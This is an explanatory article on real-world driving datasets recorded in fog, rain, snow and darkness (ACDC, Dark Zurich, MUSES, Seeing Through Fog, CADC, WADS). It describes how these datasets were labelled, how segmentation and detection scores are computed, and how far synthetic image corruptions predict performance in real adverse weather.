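# Real driving datasets of fog, rain, snow and night, and what they show about perception and synthetic tests

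## What are adverse-condition driving datasets, and how are results on them read?

An adverse-condition driving dataset is a collection of recordings made from a car in real fog, rain, snow or darkness and labeled with what they show. Researchers use these datasets to test the software that automated cars use to interpret their surroundings. Few such datasets exist. Most driving datasets consist of images from clear days, and most of the models being tested were trained on such images.

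"Adverse condition" here means real fog, rain, snow or night at the time of recording. *ACDC* (Sakaridis, Dai and Van Gool, 2021) defines the opposite, the normal condition, as daytime and clear weather, with good visibility and no snow on the ground.

### What a perception model does in a car

*Perception and Sensing for Autonomous Vehicles Under Adverse Weather Conditions* (Zhang, Carballo and colleagues, 2021) describes automated driving as a chain. Sensors record the scene, and perception software identifies and locates cars, pedestrians, signs and obstacles from the raw signal. Tracking software estimates where the moving ones are heading, a planner picks a path that avoids them, and a controller turns that path into steering, throttle and braking. Errors carry through to later stages, so if the perception software misses a pedestrian, the planner can't account for that person when it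 picks a path.

The main sensors are cameras, radar and lidar. A lidar measures distance by timing reflected laser pulses and returns a set of 3D points. Radar does something similar with radio waves, at a coarser resolution. Zhang and colleagues call the camera the one sensor a car cannot do without, and also one of the most vulnerable in bad weather.

Most of the testing covers two perception tasks. In semantic segmentation, a model assigns a class, such as road or person, to every pixel of an image. In object detection, it draws a rectangular box around each object and assigns the object a class. Some detectors use lidar points instead of images and place the boxes in three dimensions.

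Public tests matter because it is hard to tell from operators' statements how well their models perform. Zhang and colleagues reported in 2021 that a driverless shuttle at the University of Michigan stopped running whenever its wipers had to work continuously. Waymo reports in *Creating an all-weather Driver* (2025) that its robotaxis handle rain, fog, sandstorms and freezing temperatures, and that it is still extending them to snowier weather. These accounts describe whole driving systems, so outsiders cannot work out from them how well the camera model inside copes. With a public dataset, they can at least measure models they can run themselves.

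### The five main datasets

ACDC, the Adverse Conditions Dataset with Correspondences, contains 4,006 camera images labeled for semantic segmentation, split almost equally among fog, night, rain and snow. Dark Zurich, an earlier set of camera images for segmentation, is for night alone and was released with *Map-Guided Curriculum Domain Adaptation and Uncertainty-Aware Evaluation for Semantic Nighttime Image Segmentation* (Sakaridis, Dai and Van Gool, 2020). *Seeing Through Fog Without Seeing Fog* (Bijelic, Gruber and colleagues, 2019) introduced an object detection dataset, commonly called Seeing Through Fog, recorded in fog, snow and rain with cameras, lidar and radar. *Canadian Adverse Driving Conditions Dataset* (Pitropov, Garcia and colleagues, 2020) presents CADC, a 3D detection dataset recorded on winter drives in Ontario with eight cameras and a lidar.

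*BDD100K* (Yu, Chen and colleagues, 2018) contains 100,000 videos collected from drivers in the United States, with tags for weather and time of day. Unlike the other datasets, it was not designed to record bad weather. Researchers can use the tags to divide the images into condition splits, each with one weather or time-of-day label, and compare a detector's scores across them.

### Why a model trained on clear days may fail

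A perception model today is usually a neural network that learned from examples labelled by people. During training, an algorithm adjusts the network until its outputs match the labels. The network comes to rely on whatever the training images have in common, which may be a crisp edge between road and kerb or a bright sky at the top, and this works as long as new images resemble the training images.

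Each adverse condition changes the sensor data in a different way. Fog reduces contrast and colour, especially for distant objects. At night, as Sakaridis and colleagues describe in the Dark Zurich paper, camera images suffer from underexposure, noise and motion blur, and artificial lamps cast patterns of light that don't occur in daytime. Falling snow disturbs the sensors, and Pitropov and colleagues note that it then settles on the ground and the lenses and changes how the whole street looks.

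Even ordinary changes in light can affect a network's scores. In *The Cityscapes Dataset for Semantic Urban Scene Understanding*, Cordts, Enzweiler and colleagues (2016) tested a segmentation network on images from cold and warm days. It scored 4.5 points above its overall result on the cold, mostly cloudy days and 0.9 points below it on the warm, sunny ones. A network trained specifically for one kind of day improved on that kind but not on the balanced test set. None of the images were taken in heavy rain or snow.

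Cityscapes is the normal-condition street dataset on which most of the tested segmentation models were trained. It has 5,000 finely labelled images, 2,975 of them for training, from cities in and around Germany. Cordts and colleagues left out heavy rain and snow on purpose because they believed such conditions need specialised techniques and datasets. ACDC uses the same 19 classes, so researchers can run a Cityscapes model on it without changing anything.

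### Why real adverse data are scarce

Zhang and colleagues cite a global average of precipitation 11% of the time, but the severe weather that blinds sensors is rare. Bijelic and colleagues put thick fog at 0.01% of typical driving in North America. Even in foggy regions, they report, fog that cuts visibility below 50 m occurs at most 15 times a year, so a car recording ordinary drives will collect almost none of it. They went looking for dense fog over 10,000 km of driving in northern Europe and obtained about 1,000 labelled frames of it.

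Unlike bad weather, night can be recorded every day, but labeled night images are scarce. About half of the BDD100K videos were recorded at night, yet in their ACDC paper, Sakaridis and colleagues counted only 345 night images and 23 fog images among the 10,000 BDD100K images with segmentation labels.

Images taken in bad weather or at night take longer to label. A finely labelled Cityscapes image took more than an hour and a half on average, while an ACDC image took 3.3 hours, or about 13,000 hours for the whole dataset. The difficulty is partly that adverse images contain invalid regions, which an annotator cannot identify from that image alone. An unlit pavement in a night image, for example, may be plain black. The annotators of ACDC and Dark Zurich could consult a normal-condition image of the same place. Without one, they would have had to leave the region blank or guess, which introduces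 errors into the labels. Sakaridis and colleagues judge the adverse-condition segmentation labels of BDD100K unreliable for this reason.

### How to read the scores

The usual score for segmentation rests on intersection over union, or IoU. For one class, it compares the pixels that the model gave to the class with the pixels that truly belong to it:

IoU = TP / (TP + FP + FN)

TP (true positives) is the number of pixels the model correctly assigned to the class, FP (false positives) is the number it wrongly assigned to the class, and FN (false negatives) is the number of the class's pixels it missed. Suppose 100 pixels show a pedestrian and the model marks 90 pixels as pedestrian, 70 of them correctly. Then TP is 70, FP is 20 and FN is 30, so the IoU is 70 / (70 + 20 + 30), or about 58%. This is lower than the 70% of pedestrian pixels the model found because IoU penalises false positives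 as well as misses.

Each class's IoU is calculated from pixel counts over the whole test set, not image by image, and unlabelled pixels are excluded. Mean IoU, or mIoU, averages the classes with equal weight, so missing every bicycle lowers the score as much as missing all the road, although road covers far more of the picture. Within a class, a car close to the camera affects the score much more than a distant one because it fills more pixels. Even a method that ignores the image can score above zero. Cordts and colleagues got roughly 10% on Cityscapes by always predicting the most frequent label at each pixel position.

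Detection scores also use IoU, calculated as the area that the predicted and true boxes share divided by the total area they cover. At the common threshold of 50%, a box of exactly the right size can be up to a third of its width too far to one side and still count as correct. A detector also gives each box a confidence score, and lowering the cut-off for this score finds more of the objects but produces more false alarms. Average precision (AP) summarizes this trade-off in one number for each class, and mAP50 is the average AP over classes at an IoU threshold of 50%.

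Many papers use a stricter AP, which averages over thresholds from 50% to 95%, and the two are easy to confuse. In *Benchmarking Robustness in Object Detection*, Michaelis, Mitzkus and colleagues (2019) report a score of 80.5 for the detector Faster R-CNN on one collection of everyday photographs with the 50% rule, and 36.3 for the same type of detector on another collection with the stricter rule. The collections also differ in difficulty, so the stricter rule explains only part of the gap, but a respectable detector can score 36 under it.

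The drop in a model's score from normal to adverse conditions measures the effect of weather. If a model scores 60 in normal conditions and 45 in fog, its absolute drop is 15 points and its relative drop is 25%. The two measures can rank models differently. A second model that falls from 40 to 28 has a smaller absolute drop (12 points) but a larger relative drop (30%). Neither measure shows which model performs better in fog, which in this example is the first, with a score of 45 against 28.

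In *How Reliable Are Object Detection Models Beyond Clear Weather?*, Mahin, Das and colleagues (2026) use the relative drop but record it as zero when a model scores higher in bad weather than in clear weather. A zero can therefore mean that the model improved, and an average over several conditions can overstate the loss.

They ran a source-only evaluation, training the detectors only on normal conditions and testing them on adverse ones with no adaptation. Researchers who want a better model would add real or artificial images of fog or darkness to the training data. Leaving these out shows how well a model trained in clear weather performs in adverse conditions without that help.

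A drop in score under adverse conditions may only partly reflect a lack of those conditions in the training data. Yu and colleagues trained one detector on 30,000 daytime images from BDD100K and another on 30,000 non-daytime images. The daytime detector scored 30.6 AP on daytime test images and 23.6 on non-daytime ones, a drop of 7 points, or 23%. The non-daytime detector scored 25.3 on the same non-daytime test images, less than 2 points higher. Much of the remaining gap probably comes from the test images, which may be harder to interpret or contain different objects.

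That comparison at least uses a single dataset, whereas Mahin and colleagues take the normal score from BDD100K and the adverse scores from ACDC. The country and the camera therefore change along with the weather, and the drop in score includes the effects of all three.

### The cheap alternative

Because real recordings cost so much, many researchers make bad images out of good ones. A synthetic corruption is a degradation such as noise, blur or fog that a program computes onto a clean image. The standard set comes from Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019), in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, and goes by the name Common Corruptions. It has 15 types in four groups:

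- noise: Gaussian, shot and impulse noise
- blur: defocus, frosted glass, motion and zoom
- weather: snow, frost, fog and brightness
- digital: contrast, elastic distortion, pixelation and JPEG compression

Each type comes at five severities, which makes 75 degraded versions of every image. Hendrycks and Dietterich intended the set for testing and advise against training on it, because it is meant to show how a model handles degradations it was not trained on.

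They applied the corruptions to ImageNet, a large collection of general photographs. Michaelis and colleagues adapted the code to images of any size and ran it on Cityscapes, among other datasets. The 500 Cityscapes validation images yield 37,500 test images, which need no new labels because the original ones still fit. The comparison is also cleaner than any comparison between real images, because the street, the camera and the parked cars are the same in both versions and only the corruption differs.

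These synthetic images may not represent real weather. The list omits rain and night, two of the four conditions in ACDC. The synthetic fog is a random cloud texture laid over the picture, so it doesn't hide distant objects first, as real fog does by thickening with distance. No program in the set puts snow on the road or turns on the headlights of oncoming cars.

The two main questions are how much accuracy models lose in real fog, rain, snow and darkness, and whether their scores on synthetic corruptions predict how they will do in those conditions. Agnihotri, Schader and colleagues (2025), in *Are Synthetic Corruptions A Reliable Proxy For Real-World Corruptions?*, explain why the second question matters in practice. If the two kinds of score are closely correlated, developers can test cheaply on synthetic images; if not, they still need extensive testing on real recordings. However, "predict"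 can mean more than one thing, since a synthetic test might rank ten models correctly and still be far off on how many points each will lose on a foggy road.

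## How do ACDC and Dark Zurich label what a person can hardly see?

A model's score at night or in fog depends partly on which pixels the annotators labelled. If they skip every patch they can't recognise, the test covers only the easier parts of each image. If they guess, the model loses points wherever it is right and they are wrong.

For the Dark Zurich paper, Sakaridis and colleagues inspected the 345 labelled night images in BDD100K and found severe errors in about 70% of them. Only 87 seemed free of obvious errors. Annotators had to guess at dark regions and did especially badly there, and they often labelled sky as building. For Dark Zurich, and later for ACDC, the team therefore also recorded every route in good conditions, so that annotators could compare two images of the same place.

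### Recording Dark Zurich

The team mounted a GoPro Hero 5 action camera at the top of a car's windscreen and drove several laps in separate parts of Zurich. They repeated each lap on the same day, from daylight through twilight into night. A program then used GPS readings to pair each twilight or night image with the daytime image taken nearest to the same spot.

Dark Zurich reserves one lap for validation and another for testing. The remaining laps supplied 3,041 day, 2,920 twilight and 2,416 night images, taken one second apart and unlabelled. These images are for training a daytime model to handle night in steps. The method first prepares the model for twilight and has it label the real twilight images. It then corrects those labels using the daytime images and uses them to prepare the model for night. A source-only evaluation needs only the labelled images.

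The team took one night image every 50 m or 20 s, whichever came first, from the two reserved laps. Annotators labelled 201 of these in fine detail, 151 for testing and 50 for validation. Each labelled image has a daytime partner, and these pairs bring the whole dataset to 8,779 images. A test set of 151 images from one lap in one city is small, and a score on it may reflect those streets as much as the effect of night. Still, the only other dataset with fine and reliable night labels at the time, WildDash, had 13 such images.

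The paired images line up only roughly. GPS gives the car's position, but the camera may point in a slightly different direction, or the car may be in another part of the lane. Sakaridis and colleagues tried to calculate how the camera moved between the twilight and daytime images of each pair by finding points that appear in both. In 1,852 of the 2,920 pairs, they found fewer than 14 reliable points, too few for their method. An annotator who consults the daytime image therefore has to judge by eye where a kerb or a wall is in the dark one.

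### Recording ACDC

For ACDC, Sakaridis and colleagues recorded several days of video in Switzerland, mostly in towns but also on motorways and in the countryside. Each recording has only one adverse condition, so they recorded fog in daylight and without rain or snow. The snow recordings show falling snow or snow on the ground. They then kept only the stretches where the condition was intense.

These rules make the results easier to interpret, because a low score in the fog set can't be due to darkness. They also limit what the scores represent, because ACDC contains no rainy nights and its rain scores reflect heavy exposure to rain rather than an average wet day.

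For every adverse recording, the ACDC team drove the same route in normal conditions. They matched the two GPS tracks as a whole, choosing the set of pairs with the smallest overall distance. Dark Zurich had instead used the nearest daytime image, which can produce wrong matches when a route loops and the car passes the same spot more than once.

Some paired images differ in camera position as well as weather. The camera was behind the windscreen in fog, rain and snow, but in front of it at night and in normal conditions. Images taken in fog, rain and snow can therefore show droplets or reflections on the glass that are absent from their clear partners.

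The team hand-picked 1,000 images each of fog, rain and snow, and 1,006 of night, preferring complex and varied scenes. Each condition has 400 training images, 100 validation images (106 for night) and 500 test images. The team set aside half of the labelled images for testing, an unusually large share, because researchers already have plenty of clear-weather images for training.

ACDC's images are split by location, and the same split applies to all four conditions. A street in the rain training set cannot appear in the night test set, so a model can't do well by having learned that street's layout. The labels of the 2,000 test images are also withheld.

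These figures describe the 2021 release. In a November 2025 revision of the paper, Sakaridis and colleagues count 8,012 images, half of them taken in normal conditions to pair with the others. Of the 8,012, 5,509 have labels, including 1,503 normal-condition images. Researchers can use these 1,503 to test a model on the same streets without the bad weather. The labels now also cover object detection and panoptic segmentation, in which a model assigns a class to every pixel and separates individual objects, such as two cars parked bumper to bumper. *Scenario-Driven Synthetic Data Generation Framework for Visual Perception Evaluation* (2026), which uses ACDC as a real-world benchmark, lists eight object categories for it.

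### Labelling an image in two passes

In the first pass of ACDC labeling, the annotator sees only the image taken in adverse conditions. They label the pixels that unquestionably belong to one class and leave the rest blank.

In the second pass, the annotator also has the normal-condition image of the same place and the video the adverse image came from. They label the blank regions they can now identify and correct any mistakes in the draft. In one snowy image, for example, the annotator first left a patch in the lower right blank, then labelled it as road after seeing the clear image. Anything still unclear stays blank and is excluded from training and scoring. Reviewers check the labels after each pass. The 3.3 hours per image mentioned earlier cover both passes.

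Comparing the two versions gives a mask of the invalid regions. A pixel is valid if its label stayed the same and invalid if its label changed:

| First pass | Second pass | Status of the pixel |
|---|---|---|
| road | road | valid |
| blank | road | invalid |
| building | sky | invalid |
| blank | blank | not used |

Despite the name, an invalid pixel has a proper label, and it counts in the ordinary mIoU like any other pixel.

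The Dark Zurich annotators worked in a slightly different order. They first marked the regions of the night image that they could not identify, and these regions formed the mask. They then labelled the image with the daytime image beside it. The two masks therefore differ where an annotator was sure of a wrong label. For example, if an annotator confidently took a black area for a building but the clear image showed sky, its pixels are invalid in ACDC but valid in Dark Zurich.

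The second image let the annotators label much more. In Dark Zurich, they labelled 366.8 million pixels, of which 90.2 million, or about a quarter, are invalid. About 12% of all pixels still have no usable label because they remained unclear or belong to objects outside the 19 classes.

To check the labels, Sakaridis and colleagues had different people label 20 of the images again. The two sets of labels matched on 93.5% of the labelled pixels, and the two masks on 95%. That is good for such dark images, but large areas such as road and sky make up most of the pixels, so the figures don't show how well two people agree on a distant cyclist.

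The protocol is weaker for anything that moves, because a clear image from another drive shows the same walls, kerbs and trees but different pedestrians and traffic. An annotator can't use it to determine whether a dark shape beside the road was a person. The ACDC annotators could also watch the video, where the car may get closer to the shape or light it with its headlights. The Dark Zurich annotators relied on a single daytime image. The labels in invalid regions are therefore probably more complete for buildings and road than for people, although a missed pedestrian is the team's example of why these regions matter.

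Because the paired images don't line up exactly, the annotators drew coarse outlines in invalid regions of Dark Zurich and left blank strips where the true boundary might be. This avoids wrong labels but makes the test less strict about exact outlines in the dark.

### A score that allows for uncertainty

Ordinary mIoU requires a model to assign a class to every pixel. In a car, a confident wrong label may be more harmful than no label, since a planner can slow down for a region that the perception software reports as unreadable. The Dark Zurich paper introduced the uncertainty-aware IoU (UIoU), which gives credit for such reports.

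Most segmentation networks can already produce a confidence value for each pixel without retraining. In a final step called softmax, the network calculates a probability for each of the 19 classes at every pixel and outputs the class with the highest one. That highest probability serves as the model's confidence and lies between 1/19, or about 5%, and 100%. The tester picks a threshold and replaces every prediction whose confidence is below it with "invalid".

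For one class, the score is then:

UIoU = (TP + TI) / (TP + TI + FP + FN + FI)

TP, FP and FN are the same as in ordinary IoU. TI (true invalids) is the number of the class's pixels that both the model and the mask mark as invalid. FI (false invalids) is the number of the class's pixels that the model marks as invalid although a person could identify them. If the model marks nothing as invalid, TI and FI are zero and UIoU equals IoU.

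The pedestrian example from the previous section shows the effect. Of 100 pedestrian pixels, the model found 70 and missed 30, and it wrongly marked 20 other pixels as pedestrian, for an IoU of 58%. Suppose that 20 of the missed pixels and 10 of the wrongly marked ones lie in a shadow that the mask marks as invalid. The table gives the pedestrian score for different uses of the "invalid" answer:

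| What the model does | TP | TI | FP | FN | FI | UIoU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Names a class for every pixel | 70 | 0 | 20 | 30 | 0 | 58% |
| Declares the shadow invalid | 70 | 20 | 10 | 10 | 0 | 82% |
| Also declares 15 visible pedestrian pixels invalid | 55 | 20 | 10 | 10 | 15 | 68% |
| Declares everything invalid | 0 | 20 | 0 | 0 | 80 | 20% |

Marking the shadow as uncertain raises the score by 24 points, because the 20 missed pixels become true invalids and the 10 false positives drop out of the pedestrian count. Marking too many pixels as uncertain lowers the score again, and a model that marks every pixel as uncertain scores lowest.

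In an invalid region, predicting the correct class earns the same credit as predicting "invalid", so a model that can recognize more in the dark than a person is not penalized for it. On a visible pixel, predicting "invalid" lowers the score of the pixel's own class as much as predicting a wrong class would. A wrong class lowers the overall score slightly more, because it also adds a false positive to another class.

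Sakaridis and colleagues prove that UIoU exceeds IoU at some threshold if a model is always less confident on invalid pixels than on valid ones and gets at least one invalid pixel wrong. Real models' confidence doesn't separate valid and invalid pixels this cleanly. The team tested four models on Dark Zurich, none trained to recognise invalid regions, and the best UIoU of each was about 2 to 3 points above its IoU. So the models did tend to be less confident where people had trouble. The gain is somewhat inflated because the threshold was chosen for the best result on those same test images.

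The threshold can also change which model scores higher. Two of the four models were versions of the team's own adaptation method. The newer version was slightly better than the older one at low thresholds but clearly worse at high ones.

### How well confidence matches the masks

In the ACDC paper, Sakaridis and colleagues avoided having to choose a single confidence threshold. The model gives each pixel a class and a confidence between 0 and 1, and the tester averages UIoU over many thresholds in that range. This mean is called average UIoU, or AUIoU.

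The team compared three kinds of confidence. The first was a constant 100%, so that no pixel was ever invalid and AUIoU equalled ordinary IoU. The second was the softmax confidence. For the third, they used the annotators' own masks, with a confidence of 0 on every invalid pixel and 1 on every valid one. No real model could do this, but it gives an upper limit for a model whose class predictions stay the same. The results for DeepLabv3+, a widely used segmentation network, were:

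| Confidence | Fog | Night | Rain | Snow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant 100% | 68.7 | 59.2 | 73.5 | 70.5 |
| Softmax | 66.4 | 59.1 | 70.6 | 67.9 |
| True mask | 73.1 | 67.1 | 75.0 | 72.0 |

For these results, the team trained a separate copy of the network on ACDC's training images for each condition. A network trained only on Cityscapes does far worse.

Sakaridis and colleagues tested three networks in four conditions. Softmax confidence scored lower than constant confidence in ten of the twelve cases and tied in one. In the remaining case, it raised the score of an older network, DeepLabv2, by half a point at night. They conclude that softmax is a poor stand-in for confidence.

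That judgment may be too harsh, because averaging over thresholds puts softmax at a disadvantage. Suppose a model labels a clearly visible pixel correctly with 80% confidence. At every threshold above 0.8, the pixel counts as a false invalid, so the model loses credit for it at a fifth of the thresholds. A model that always reports 100% confidence keeps full credit, even if its real accuracy is much lower. The Dark Zurich result, a gain of 2 to 3 points at the best threshold, suggests that softmax confidence contains some useful information. But that result came from a different test set and mostly different models, so the two results can't show whether the judgment is too harsh.

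Training a model on the masks did not solve the problem either. ACDC took an existing method that learns to segment an image and detect unusual regions at the same time, and used the masks to train the detection part. The learned confidence gave an AUIoU of 52.0, compared with 53.0 for constant confidence.

At night, the true masks raised DeepLabv3+'s score by 7.9 points, from 59.2 to 67.1, and the other two networks' scores by about 9. The gains were between 4 and 5 points in fog and about 1.5 in rain and snow. Darkness evidently hides more from people than the other conditions do, at least in these recordings.

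With the true mask, the score doesn't count errors in regions that a person couldn't identify. DeepLabv3+ still fell 33 points short of a perfect score at night, all from errors in regions that a person could label from the night image alone. Invalid regions explain about 8 of the 41 points it initially lacked at night, and less than 2 of about 27 in rain. Missing information in the image therefore doesn't explain most of the errors, at least by the standard of what a person can recognise.

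### MUSES: the same protocol with more sensors

*MUSES*, by Brödermann, Bruggemann and colleagues including Sakaridis and Van Gool, extended the protocol to a car with an ordinary camera, a lidar, a radar and an event camera. An event camera registers changes in brightness at each pixel instead of taking whole pictures. The team recorded in Switzerland between November 2022 and July 2023, and drove each route from the adverse conditions again in clear daytime weather.

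The dataset has 2,500 labelled images: 500 from clear days, 1,000 from days with fog, rain or snow, and 1,000 from nights, split equally among clear weather, fog, rain and snow. Unlike ACDC, it includes rain and fog in the dark. The camera sat in a waterproof box behind a window with a water-repellent coating, and the team regularly wiped the window clean.

Annotators again labelled each image in two passes. In the second, they could consult the lidar and event data, a brightened version of the image, the neighbouring video frames and the matching normal-condition sequence. The lidar and event data partly solve the problem with moving objects, because they were recorded at the same moment as the camera image. Annotators still labelled the camera image, not the lidar points. In fog, 22.3% of the objects they labelled had no lidar points on them.

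The MUSES labels are panoptic, so an annotator may not recognise what a pixel shows, or may know that it belongs to a car but not which of two overlapping cars. MUSES records these two kinds of difficulty separately. Annotating an image took 4.6 hours on average, divided equally between the passes.

The second pass raised the share of labeled pixels by 10.3 percentage points, to 78.5%, and the number of labeled objects by about half. Coverage increased most in fog and at night.

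Brödermann and colleagues also measured how much these additional labels change a model's score. They used panoptic quality (PQ), which counts a predicted segment as a match if its IoU with a labelled one is above 50%. PQ is the sum of the matches' IoUs divided by the number of matches plus half the number of unmatched segments, predicted or labelled. One camera-only model scored 58.0 against the labels from the first pass and 46.9 against the labels from the second. The model and images were the same both times, so the 11-point difference comes entirely from the labels. A dataset whose annotators saw only the adverse image is likely to make models look better in bad conditions than they are.

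The extra sensors help models as well as annotators. A model that used all four sensors scored 53.6, compared with 46.9 for the camera alone. At night, the scores were 49.7 and 39.4. Part of this advantage may be due to the labels. Annotators needed the lidar or event data to label some objects, and a camera-only model has little chance of finding those.

To score confidence, the team adapted PQ much as UIoU adapts IoU. A pixel that the model correctly reports as difficult matches any label, but an easy pixel reported as difficult counts as an error. Averaged over 256 combinations of thresholds, the score was 46.9 with constant confidence, 44.3 with the model's own confidence and 75.2 with the annotators' difficulty maps. This last score is the upper limit, and it is much further above the other two than in ACDC, probably because PQ counts objects instead of pixels. Accepting any label for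 the few dark pixels of a distant car barely changes the IoU of its class, but in PQ it can turn the car from a complete miss into a match.

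## What do Seeing Through Fog, CADC and the BDD100K weather tags contain?

ACDC, Dark Zurich and MUSES are mainly for testing segmentation, while Seeing Through Fog, CADC and BDD100K have the bounding boxes needed to test object detection. These three differ in how they record the severity of the weather. Annotators of Seeing Through Fog judged visibility by eye, and the CADC team counted the snowflakes that a lidar picked up near the car. A BDD100K image has only a tag such as "rainy", so a user can't tell whether a five-point drop in a detector's score happened in a downpour or on a damp road.

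### Seeing Through Fog

Bijelic and colleagues drove a test car through Germany, Sweden, Denmark and Finland for two weeks in February 2019 and another two in December. They covered 10,000 km and collected 1.4 million frames at ten per second. That is about 39 hours of recording, too little for the whole distance, so the car must have recorded only part of the way. Annotators labelled every 100th frame, so labelled frames from one recording are 10 seconds apart and mostly show different traffic.

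The car carried five kinds of sensor for detecting objects:

| Sensor | What it measures | Specifications |
|---|---|---|
| Stereo camera | Visible light, through two lenses 20 cm apart | 1920 × 1024 pixels, 30 images per second |
| Gated camera | Reflections of its own infrared laser flash from a chosen range of distances | 1280 × 720 pixels, 120 images per second |
| Thermal camera | Heat radiation | 640 × 480 pixels, 30 images per second |
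| Two lidars | Distance and strength of reflected laser pulses | 64 and 32 beams, ranges of 100 m and 120 m |
| Radar | Position and speed of objects | Range of 200 m, resolution of 1° |

The team wanted sensors that fail in different circumstances. An ordinary camera gets worse in the dark, whereas lidar and radar send out their own signal, so they work equally well at night. Fog scatters a lidar's laser light but hardly affects a radar's much longer waves. The radar's weakness is its one-degree resolution, which at 100 m is about 1.7 m, roughly the width of a car.

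The gated camera, the least familiar of these sensors, sends out a short laser flash and, after a delay, opens its shutter very briefly. Light takes 0.4 microseconds to reach a car 60 m away and return, but less than 0.07 microseconds to return from fog 10 m away. If the shutter opens after 0.07 microseconds, the camera misses the glare from the nearby fog but still records the reflection from the car. The camera varies the delay to take pictures of several overlapping distance ranges, and software can estimate depth from these pictures.

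Annotators sorted the labelled frames by weather. About 5,500 are clear, 1,000 show light fog, 1,000 show dense fog and 4,000 show snow or rain. These rounded figures add up to 11,500, but DENSE, the European research project behind the dataset, gives the total as 12,000.

Seeing Through Fog classes fog as light when visibility is below 1 km and as dense when it is below 100 m. Annotators estimated visibility from the recordings because the car's weather station measured temperature, humidity and wind speed but not visibility. Bijelic and colleagues found that extreme weather was local and changed quickly, so a single recording can pass through several categories.

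The 1 km limit is the usual meteorological definition of fog, but it is generous for a driving test. Meteorologists define visibility, roughly, as the distance at which 5% of an object's contrast is left. In even fog, contrast falls exponentially with distance:

remaining contrast = 0.05^(d / V)

Here d is the distance to the object and V is the visibility. A car 50 m away keeps 86% of its contrast at a visibility of 1 km, 22% at 100 m and 5% at 50 m. A car at this distance therefore looks almost normal at the upper end of the light-fog category, so a good score in light fog is weak evidence that a detector can handle fog. The dense category also covers a wide range of conditions.

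The other categories are mixed too. If fog occurred together with rain or snow, annotators labelled the frame as rainy or snowy, depending on the state of the road. Bijelic and colleagues then combined rain and snow in their experiments, so their results can't show which of the two did more harm. "Clear" refers only to the weather and includes night frames, so it is broader than the normal condition defined earlier. Users can make narrower splits with the dataset's tags for time of day and road condition.

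The team divided the data by recording, not by frame, and each recording lasted 5 to 60 minutes. As in ACDC, the training and test locations don't overlap. The team intended the detectors to train only on clear frames because it considered its adverse frames too few.

### Fog of a known density

Researchers can't control fog on the road, and a foggy frame recorded there has no clear counterpart with the same cars in the same places. Bijelic and colleagues therefore also recorded in a fog chamber, which produces artificial fog. They collected 35,000 frames there, just under an hour of recording, and labelled 1,500 of them. These cover visibilities of 30, 40 and 50 m, each in daytime and night-time lighting, with an average of 250 labelled frames per combination.

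All three visibilities count as dense fog. By the formula above, a car 30 m away keeps 5% of its contrast at a visibility of 30 m and 17% at 50 m. A tester can compare the three levels without relying on anyone's estimate of the visibility, and can compare sensors on the same staged scene. The scenes vary little, though, because a chamber holds only a few vehicles and people at short range. A score from it is therefore weak evidence of performance on distant traffic on a foggy motorway.

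A related DENSE benchmark varies the weather in finer steps. It has 1,600 samples from four staged street scenes, by day and night, in clear air, light rain, heavy rain and fog at 17 visibilities from 20 to 100 m. It tests distance estimation rather than object detection.

### CADC

Pitropov and colleagues recorded CADC on three days in March 2018 and February 2019 around Waterloo, Ontario. Eight cameras covered 360° around the car, and its roof lidar had 32 beams. The Seeing Through Fog cameras faced forward, and the stereo pair had a field of view of about 40°.

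CADC has 75 sequences, with 7,000 labelled lidar scans and 56,000 matching camera images. Each sequence lasts 15 to 30 seconds and has a labelled scan roughly every 0.3 seconds. The labelled part covers about 35 minutes of driving, over 13 km of road. Scans this close together show nearly the same scene, so 7,000 of them contain far less variety than 7,000 frames from Seeing Through Fog. But researchers can use them to test tracking, because each object keeps the same identifier throughout a sequence.

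The CADC labels are 3D boxes drawn by the company Scale AI. Each box gives the object's position, size and orientation, and the number of lidar points inside it. A tester can use that number to leave out objects that the lidar didn't hit in a given scan.

To grade snowfall, Pitropov and colleagues used the lidar itself as a snow gauge, in three steps:

1. They cut out the part of the scan closest to the car, a block 8 m long and 8 m wide that reaches from 3 m below the lidar to 10 m above it.
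2. They ran a filter called Dynamic Radius Outlier Removal (DROR) on this block. The filter removes isolated points, since reflections from a wall or a car lie close together while snowflakes float apart. Points on solid objects also spread out with distance, so the filter searches a wider area around points that are farther away.
3. They took the number of removed points as the number of snowflakes that the lidar had detected.

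The count determines the grade of the whole drive:

| Grade | Points removed |
|---|---|
| Light | 25–249 |
| Medium | 250–499 |
| Heavy | 500–749 |
| Extreme | 750–1,500 |

This method gives the same answer every time, unlike an annotator's estimate. It also measures how much clutter the snow adds to the scan, which is what matters to a lidar detector. The count is less useful for cameras because it doesn't show how far one could see or whether slush had covered a lens. It also doesn't measure snow on the ground. The team recorded that separately, and the road was covered in 57 sequences and bare in 18.

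CADC has no normal-condition recordings and no grade for a drive without snowfall. To measure how much snowfall lowers a perception score, a tester must either take the normal score from another dataset, with other streets and often another lidar, or compare light snowfall with extreme snowfall within CADC. The second comparison is better controlled but may still be confounded, because CADC was recorded on only three days and most of the extreme snowfall could come from a single day and a few streets.

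The object counts show what a CADC score mostly measures:

| Object | Boxes | Parked | Stopped | Moving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car | 281,941 | 193,246 | 18,002 | 70,693 |
| Truck | 20,411 | 9,959 | 2,060 | 8,392 |
| Bus | 4,867 | 476 | 1,513 | 2,878 |
| Bicycle | 785 | 520 | 0 | 265 |
| Horse and buggy | 75 | 0 | 75 | 0 |

An average scan has 40 car boxes, and 69% of all car boxes are around parked cars. A detector can therefore score well on cars largely by finding parked ones, although moving cars are usually more urgent for a driver. The "car" class also includes vans and SUVs.

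These are counts of boxes, and one object can have many. All 75 boxes for a horse and buggy belong to the same one, which the annotators boxed again in each scan. The 265 boxes for bicycles with a rider may likewise come from only a handful of cyclists, too few for a reliable score. Pedestrians have 62,851 boxes, but fewer than 2% of these are for children.

### WADS: a label for every snowflake

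Bounding boxes let a tester check whether a detector missed a car in the snow, but they are of little help in testing software meant to remove the snow, because they don't show which of the other lidar points are snowflakes. Kurup and Bos (2021), in *DSOR*, introduced the Winter Adverse Driving dataSet (WADS) for this purpose. They recorded it on Michigan's Upper Peninsula, in an area that gets about 5 m of snow in an average year.

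Annotators assigned every lidar point to one of 22 classes, including new ones for falling snow and for the snow that traffic and ploughs pile up beside the road. The piles can change within a day, which may cause errors when a car finds its position by comparing the scene with a stored map. The recording car also carried ordinary and thermal cameras, but the labels are for the lidar points.

One scan in the paper shows why falling snow needs its own label. Reflections from snow falling at 1.5 cm an hour, a rate Kurup and Bos call moderate, hid two oncoming vehicles from a simple detector that groups neighbouring points into objects.

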